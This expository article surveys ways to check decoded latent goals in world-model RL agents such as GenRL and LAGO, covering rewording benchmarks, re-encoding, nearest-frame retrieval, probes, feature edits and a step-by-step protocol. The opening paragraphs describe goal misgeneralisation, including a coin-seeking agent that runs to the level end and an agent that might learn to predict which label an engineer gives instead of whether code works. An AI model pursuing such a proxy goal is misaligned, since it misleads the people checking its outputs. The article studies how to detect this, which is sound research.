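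*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a well-known example from a video game. The agent received a reward only for collecting a coin, which was normally at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It had learned to reach the place where the coin was during training.

If that agent had been trained on a latent target, the decoded picture would probably have shown the character beside the coin at the end of the level. The picture would be correct but would not distinguish between reaching the coin and reaching the end, because a complete latent state contains both the coin and its surroundings. Director's decoded Pong goals similarly contain paddles as well as a higher score.

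Watching the agent during training also doesn't settle whether it does what the picture shows. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines cases in which two goals produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. Its example is an agent that learns from correct labels to predict whether code works. The agent might learn to recognise working code or to predict which label an engineer would give. These goals lead to different predictions only when the code misleads the engineer.

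One way to find out what an agent learned is to separate things that always occurred together in training. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents to seek one object, or first one and later another, then measures how often they choose each of two objects in new environments. Strohm and colleagues ran a similar test on an agent with latent goals by swapping the two coloured zones, and the agent passed.

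More varied training helps, but agents can still learn the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found this in grid worlds with randomly varied layouts. Training methods that focus on regret, the shortfall from the best possible result in each layout, were more robust. In theory, a policy that minimises the largest expected regret avoids goal misgeneralisation, but the training methods did not always find such a policy.

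For latent-goal agents, the risk depends partly on when the agent uses its goal. Once GenRL has trained a policy for a prompt, the policy acts without access to the target. If someone moved the microwave to the other side of the kitchen, the policy might reach for its old position, and the image decoded from the target would not show this mistake. Mazzaglia and colleagues' main tests use the same simulated environments as the recordings, so they don't measure how often such failures happen.

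LAGO predicts new subgoals from the current scene at every planning step. In Kingdom, where the layout changes between episodes, it can't succeed by memorising a location. The layout of OGBench Scene hardly changes, so a subgoal predictor trained there could learn that closing the drawer means moving the arm to one fixed place. If the drawer were then somewhere else, the predicted subgoals might still show the arm going to the old place. The mistake would then be in the latent goal, and a viewer could see it in the decoded picture before the arm moved.

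## How can a decoding be checked?

Anyone who relies on a decoded goal assumes that the target fits the prompt and that the picture fits the target. These assumptions need separate tests. Barbeau and colleagues tested the first assumption without decoding anything, by checking how well LAGO's targets fit instructions in unfamiliar wording.

### LAGO's rewording benchmark

For this test, LAGO was trained on LIBERO-90, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks such as "put the moka pot on the stove". A language model wrote 20 rewordings for each of 18 instructions. Some stay close to the original ("place the moka pot on the stove"), while others share few words with it ("lift the espresso pot and rest it on the burner").

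The researchers also trained LAGO++, a version whose subgoal predictor learned from an extra 310,000 robot video clips with instructions but no actions. They discarded rewordings that closely resembled an instruction in those clips, which left 289 rewordings.

For each rewording, the model predicts the final subgoal from starting scenes it hasn't trained on. A program compares this prediction with about nine candidates, which are encodings of real frames showing the finished and half-finished states of the tasks in the same scene. A prediction is correct if the nearest candidate, by mean squared error, is the finished state of the instructed task. Random guessing would succeed about 12 per cent of the time.

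The table gives the percentage of correct predictions. Distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the rewording and the original.

| Distance from original | LAGO, 15 million parameters | LAGO++, 15 million | LAGO++, 59 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 0.01–0.06 | 93.4 | 98.4 | 98.8 |
| 0.06–0.12 | 92.0 | 97.4 | 98.4 |
| 0.12–0.19 | 77.9 | 85.8 | 91.8 |
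| 0.19–0.50 | 56.9 | 76.1 | 87.4 |
| All rewordings | 79.2 | 89.7 | 94.6 |

The perfect scores in the top row are unsurprising, because the models trained on those exact sentences. On the most distant rewordings, the base model's target was wrong 43 per cent of the time, so users who phrase tasks in their own words have good reason to inspect the target. The extra clips account for about two-thirds of the total improvement, and the larger model accounts for the rest.

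The test is fairly easy because there are few candidates. Suppose the predicted subgoal puts the pot on the edge of the stove, where it would fall off. No candidate shows that, so the nearest one may well be the finished task, and the prediction would count as correct. Barbeau and colleagues reasonably kept to one scene, because frames from other scenes would be trivially far away. A harder test could add near misses from the same scene, such as the pot beside the stove or upside down on it.

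The benchmark also doesn't run the planner, so a correct prediction doesn't mean the robot would complete the task. Since the benchmark uses no decoder, it can't show whether a picture of the subgoal would be accurate.

### Encoding the picture again

One way to test the picture is to pass it back through the encoder:

z → x̂ = dec(z) → z′ = enc(x̂)

Here z is the latent target, x̂ is the decoded picture and z′ is the latent state the encoder produces from that picture. If z′ is close to z, the picture has kept most of what the encoder can recognise in the target. In GenRL, a program could count how many of the state's variables have the same value in z and z′. In LAGO, it could measure the squared error between the patch features of z and z′.

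The result needs a baseline, because even an ordinary state changes slightly. In a made-up example with 32 variables, real frames put through the same loop keep 30 options on average. If the target for "pour a glass of milk" keeps only 17, the decoder has probably drawn a familiar kitchen in place of an unfamiliar combination of options, which a viewer couldn't tell from the picture alone.

A good match can still be misleading. If the connector turned the milk prompt into a valid state with the arm beside the kettle, that state would pass the check, because the picture would show it accurately even though it is the wrong target. The encoder and decoder may also share a weakness. If neither captures a small ball, a target without the ball will match a picture without it. In Director, a correct picture could fail the check, because Director's goals can include velocities that a still image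 doesn't show.

Mazzaglia and colleagues don't report re-encoding their decoded prompts, and neither do Barbeau and colleagues for LAGO's subgoals, so for these systems the check is a proposal. A related test exists for rollouts. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, let a world model predict ahead through a recorded series of actions, then compared the predicted latent state with the encoding of what really happened. They call the result latent rollout consistency:

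LRC(H) = R²( z_H, ẑ_H )

where ẑ_H is the state predicted H steps ahead and z_H is the state encoded from the real observations. R² is the share of the variation in z_H that the prediction accounts for. It is 100 per cent for a perfect prediction and zero for one no better than always guessing the average.

Three world models were tested on simple control tasks, including one in which a moving cart has to swing a pole upright. When LeWM, the JEPA that learns its encoder from scratch, learned from images, its consistency was 96.7 per cent at ten steps, but it earned only 151 points on the task. The consistency of TD-MPC2, which received one camera frame and the true velocities, fell from 79.5 per cent at ten steps to 5 per cent at 30, yet it earned 865 points, almost as many as a version that received the simulator's exact state.

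An agent can therefore succeed with inaccurate predictions and fail with accurate ones, at least over short periods. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider point out that swinging up the pole takes longer than the 30 steps they tested. They also suggest that TD-MPC2's policy may contain useful information that its predictions lack. Re-encoding a goal would have the same limit, since it tests the picture and not whether the agent can reach the goal shown.

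### Nearest real frames

A user can also bypass the decoder by searching the training recordings for the frames whose latent states are closest to the target, since real frames can't contain invented detail. If the decoded target shows an open kitchen cabinet and the ten nearest frames all show a closed one, then either the decoder invented the open door or the target goes beyond the recordings. Either way, the user has reason to doubt that the agent can open the cabinet.

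Researchers have already used retrieval tests on latent goals. Strohm and colleagues compared their predicted goals with rendered frames from each stage of a push, and LAGO's benchmark is also a retrieval test. For GenRL, such a test is still a proposal. The walker's recordings contain 2.5 million images, which a program would have to encode only once.

If the program measures closeness with GenRL's own reward, the top-ranked recorded sequences show which of the recorded behaviours would earn the policy the most reward. Suppose the prompt is "activate the light", and half of the top 20 sequences show an arm near the switch with the light off. The user would then know, before training anything, that the policy could earn a high reward without turning on the light, even if the decoded target shows the light on. This search only requires someone to look at the results, whereas Wang and colleagues'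 comparison of rewards with true scores requires a scoring formula for each task.

The quick preview suggested earlier, a search for the recorded clips most similar to the sentence, could help locate an error. If it finds clips of the right movement but the search with the latent target doesn't, the aligner or the connector has probably lost the sentence's meaning. If both searches find the wrong movement, the wording or the VLM is the more likely cause.

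Even the nearest frame can be a poor match for an unusual goal, such as the splits, or can match everything except the small object that matters. The user should look at each frame's distance from the goal as well as the frame itself, and compare that distance with the usual distance between a recorded frame and its nearest neighbour from a different recording.

### Several samples

GenRL's standard picture uses the most probable option for each variable. To see the alternatives, a user could draw 20 sequences at random from the connector's probabilities and decode each one. For the prompt "kick", this might produce 12 left-footed kicks and eight right-footed ones. An alternative with a probability of 10 per cent would appear at least once with probability

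1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

so 20 samples are enough to find most common alternatives, but not rare ones.

If all 20 videos show the same movement, the connector is producing one consistent interpretation, which could still be wrong. If they show several different movements, the user can make the prompt more specific. Variation in only the background would suggest that the prompt doesn't specify the background.

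The samples can also exaggerate the disagreement. Random draws sometimes combine options that don't belong together, so a distorted figure may come from such a mismatch rather than a real alternative. Mazzaglia and colleagues use random connector samples to create starting states for data-free training, but they don't report using samples to check a text prompt.

This check doesn't work in LAGO, which predicts one subgoal for each instruction and completion value. A user could instead enter several rewordings of the instruction and compare the decoded subgoals. If "put the moka pot on the stove" and "put the espresso maker on the stove" lead to different final scenes, at least one of the subgoals is wrong.

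### A second decoder

Training another decoder on the same frozen latent states can expose some of the first decoder's errors. The second decoder should have a different design and different random starting weights. If one decoder draws a cup on the table and the other draws an empty table, the viewer shouldn't rely on the cup.

Agreement between the two decoders is less informative, because both learn from the same recordings and would draw the fixed drawer in OGBench Scene in its usual place. A useful control is a third decoder trained on shuffled pairs, in which each latent state is matched with an image from a different moment. This decoder can learn only what scenes usually look like, so anything it draws as clearly as the other two do is not evidence about the target.

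Barbeau and colleagues don't report training two decoders for the same latent goal. This check would take longer than the others, but the extra decoder could be reused for every later prompt in the same environment.

### Probes

A probe is a small network, or just a weighted sum, that estimates one quantity, such as the height of a foot, from a frozen latent state. It outputs a number, so nobody has to judge a blurred picture. Researchers train the probe on states for which the simulator provides the correct value, then test it on new states.

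Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two world models trained on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS describes each image with 16 discrete codes, and DIAMOND is the diffusion model by Alonso and colleagues. Zhang took 10,000 frames from each game and read the true positions from the game's memory. For every layer of each model, he trained a linear probe and a small neural network, and tested them on frames they hadn't seen. These are the best linear results for Breakout, as R² on a scale where 1 is perfect:

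| Quantity | From raw pixels | From IRIS | From DIAMOND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal position | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Ball, vertical position | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Paddle position | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A negative value is worse than always guessing the average. The results for the paddle and the score are weak evidence about the world models, because a linear probe can read both directly from the pixels. The results for the ball are better evidence. Both models clearly encode its position in a more usable form than the image does, but the probes recovered its height only roughly. A small neural network did somewhat better, reaching 0.91 for the ball's horizontal position in both models, and 0.59 and 0.63 for its vertical position. In Pong, which has a simpler screen, the linear probes reached 0.97 or more for the ball's position.

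Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also used probes, and measured their error as a percentage of that of a probe trained on shuffled answers. In most cases, the error was 0 to 7 per cent for positions and 3 to 22 per cent for velocities. When TD-MPC2 and LeWM received only one camera frame at a time, the velocity error rose to about 130 per cent, so the latent state held no usable information about speed. A probe should therefore be more reliable for checking a goal of holding a pose than a goal of running fast.

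These probes read the latent states of real observations. A natural next step is to apply them to latent targets, for example to read the height of each of the walker's feet from all eight target states. But a probe returns a number even for a meaningless state, so each target should pass the re-encoding check first.

Probes can also miss faults elsewhere in the system. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider built a planner that used the true simulator as its world model, then added random errors to the predicted movements. The probes still decoded every state perfectly while the planner's reward fell.

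### The lesson of saliency maps

None of the checks so far shows which parts of a picture affect the agent's behaviour. Researchers who use saliency maps have the same problem, and many have ignored it. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used such maps as evidence. Forty of the claims were explanations of what the agent had learned, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

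A popular claim is that Breakout agents learn to aim the ball at a "tunnel", a gap in the wall of bricks. Saliency maps seem to support this, because they highlight the gap. If the claim were right, the highlighting should stay on the gap when the bricks move sideways. The paper reports that the highlighting weakened when the gap moved left and strengthened when it moved right. The agent's response depended on where the gap was, so it hadn't learned a general rule about tunnels.

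In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the maps highlighted the displayed score about as strongly as the player's own character. The paper altered the displayed score in four ways, for example by replacing it with random numbers or counting down from 3,000. The agent performed worse, by different amounts, but the highlighting followed almost the same pattern as before, so someone who saw only the maps would not have known that anything had changed.

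The paper recommends treating such maps as a source of hypotheses and stating each hypothesis so that an experiment could refute it. Its template links a visible concept to something the agent has learned, and then to a behaviour. A decoded goal can follow a similar pattern:

Suppose the decoded picture shows a red burner. If the picture is accurate, the target encodes a red burner, so the agent gets more reward when the burner is red and should turn the burner on.

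A probe can test whether the target encodes a red burner. Comparing the rewards for two frames that differ only in the burner's colour can test whether the colour affects the reward, and running a trained policy can show how the agent behaves. Decoded goals have one advantage over saliency maps, which is that GenRL's target as a whole certainly affects what the policy learns, although the effect of any single feature remains uncertain.

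### Editing one feature of the target

A researcher can test a single feature by changing it in the target and leaving the rest unchanged. To test the burner in GenRL's kitchen, the researcher would encode two images that are identical except for the burner's colour. The variables that differ between the two latent states probably record the burner. The researcher would then set those variables in the target to their values from the image with the cold burner.

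A researcher can test the reward first, since this requires no training. If sequences with a red burner get the same reward with the edited target as with the original, the red burner in the picture had no effect on the reward. If the reward changes, the researcher can train one policy on each target and compare how the two policies behave.

LAGO would be quicker to test because it has no policy to train. A researcher could replace the features of the patches covering the drawer with features from a frame where the drawer is open, then run the planner again.

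The main risk is that the edit changes more than intended. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* calls this a "fat-hand" intervention. The variables that record the burner may also record the glow on the arm, and DINOv2's features for one patch contain information about the surrounding patches. An edit can also produce a state that no real scene would produce, in which case the agent's response is weak evidence about its ordinary goals. As a control, the researcher can change the same number of variables at random and check that the effect is different.

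The studies of LAGO and GenRL don't report single-feature edits. Barbeau and colleagues replaced whole targets when they gave LAGO correct subgoals. The experiment on world action models swapped blocks of future frames, which changed the order of events rather than a single object.

Zhang edited single features, but in the latent states that IRIS uses for prediction:

h′ = h + αw

where h is the latent state, w is the direction that a probe uses to read a feature such as the ball's position, and α is the size of the change. Larger changes had a larger effect on IRIS's next prediction, with a correlation of about 0.97. At the largest reported setting, shifting the paddle's direction had about 16 times the effect of shifting the ball's.

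Zhang concludes that IRIS uses these features, but the evidence is incomplete. Larger changes along almost any direction would probably have more effect, and he reports no comparison with random directions. He also measured how much the prediction changed, but not whether the predicted ball moved to where the edit had put it. A test on latent goals should measure both.

### A protocol for one prompt

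The steps below combine these checks for the walker and the prompt "stand on one foot". The thresholds are suggestions, and all the steps before the policy test use networks that GenRL has already trained.

1. **Write the claim down first.** For example: "In all eight frames, the target has an upright torso and one foot clearly off the ground. Balancing on one foot earns more than standing on two, and the trained policy will balance." This prevents the user from adjusting the interpretation to fit the picture.
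2. **Decode the target.** Use the same settings as the reward, with the aligner on and the most probable options. Decode "standing up straight" as well. If the two videos look the same, reword the prompt.
3. **Decode 20 samples.** Count how many show a raised foot, and which foot it is. If fewer than about 15 show one, the prompt is too vague.
4. **Encode the eight frames again.** Count the options that stay the same, and do the same for 1,000 real frames. Reject the target if it does worse than 95 per cent of the real frames.
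5. **Find the 20 recorded sequences that earn the most reward.** If most of them show the walker on two feet, the reward may barely depend on the raised foot.
6. **Compare poses directly.** Place the walker in the simulator on one foot, on two feet and lying down, and compute the reward for each image. The claim fails if standing on two feet earns as much as standing on one.
7. **Edit the raised foot.** Use the first two images from step 6 to find the variables that differ, and write the two-footed options into the target. Standing on two feet should now earn more than balancing.
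8. **Train short policies.** Train three on the original target and three on the edited one, for 10,000 updates each, in data-free mode to save time.

Mazzaglia and colleagues evaluated each agent on 20 episodes, and that number would also suit this test. They have a scoring formula for this pose, but a new prompt usually doesn't have one, so someone who doesn't know which target each policy received should watch the videos and label each one as balancing, standing on two feet, hopping or something else.

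If the policies trained on the original target balance on one foot and the others stand on two feet, the raised foot in the picture helps explain the behaviour. If all six stand on two feet and earn a high reward, the reward hardly depends on the foot, even though the picture shows it raised. If the first three earn little reward and fall over, the target may be correct but too hard to reach in 10,000 updates, and the user could extend those runs to the full 50,000 before changing the prompt.
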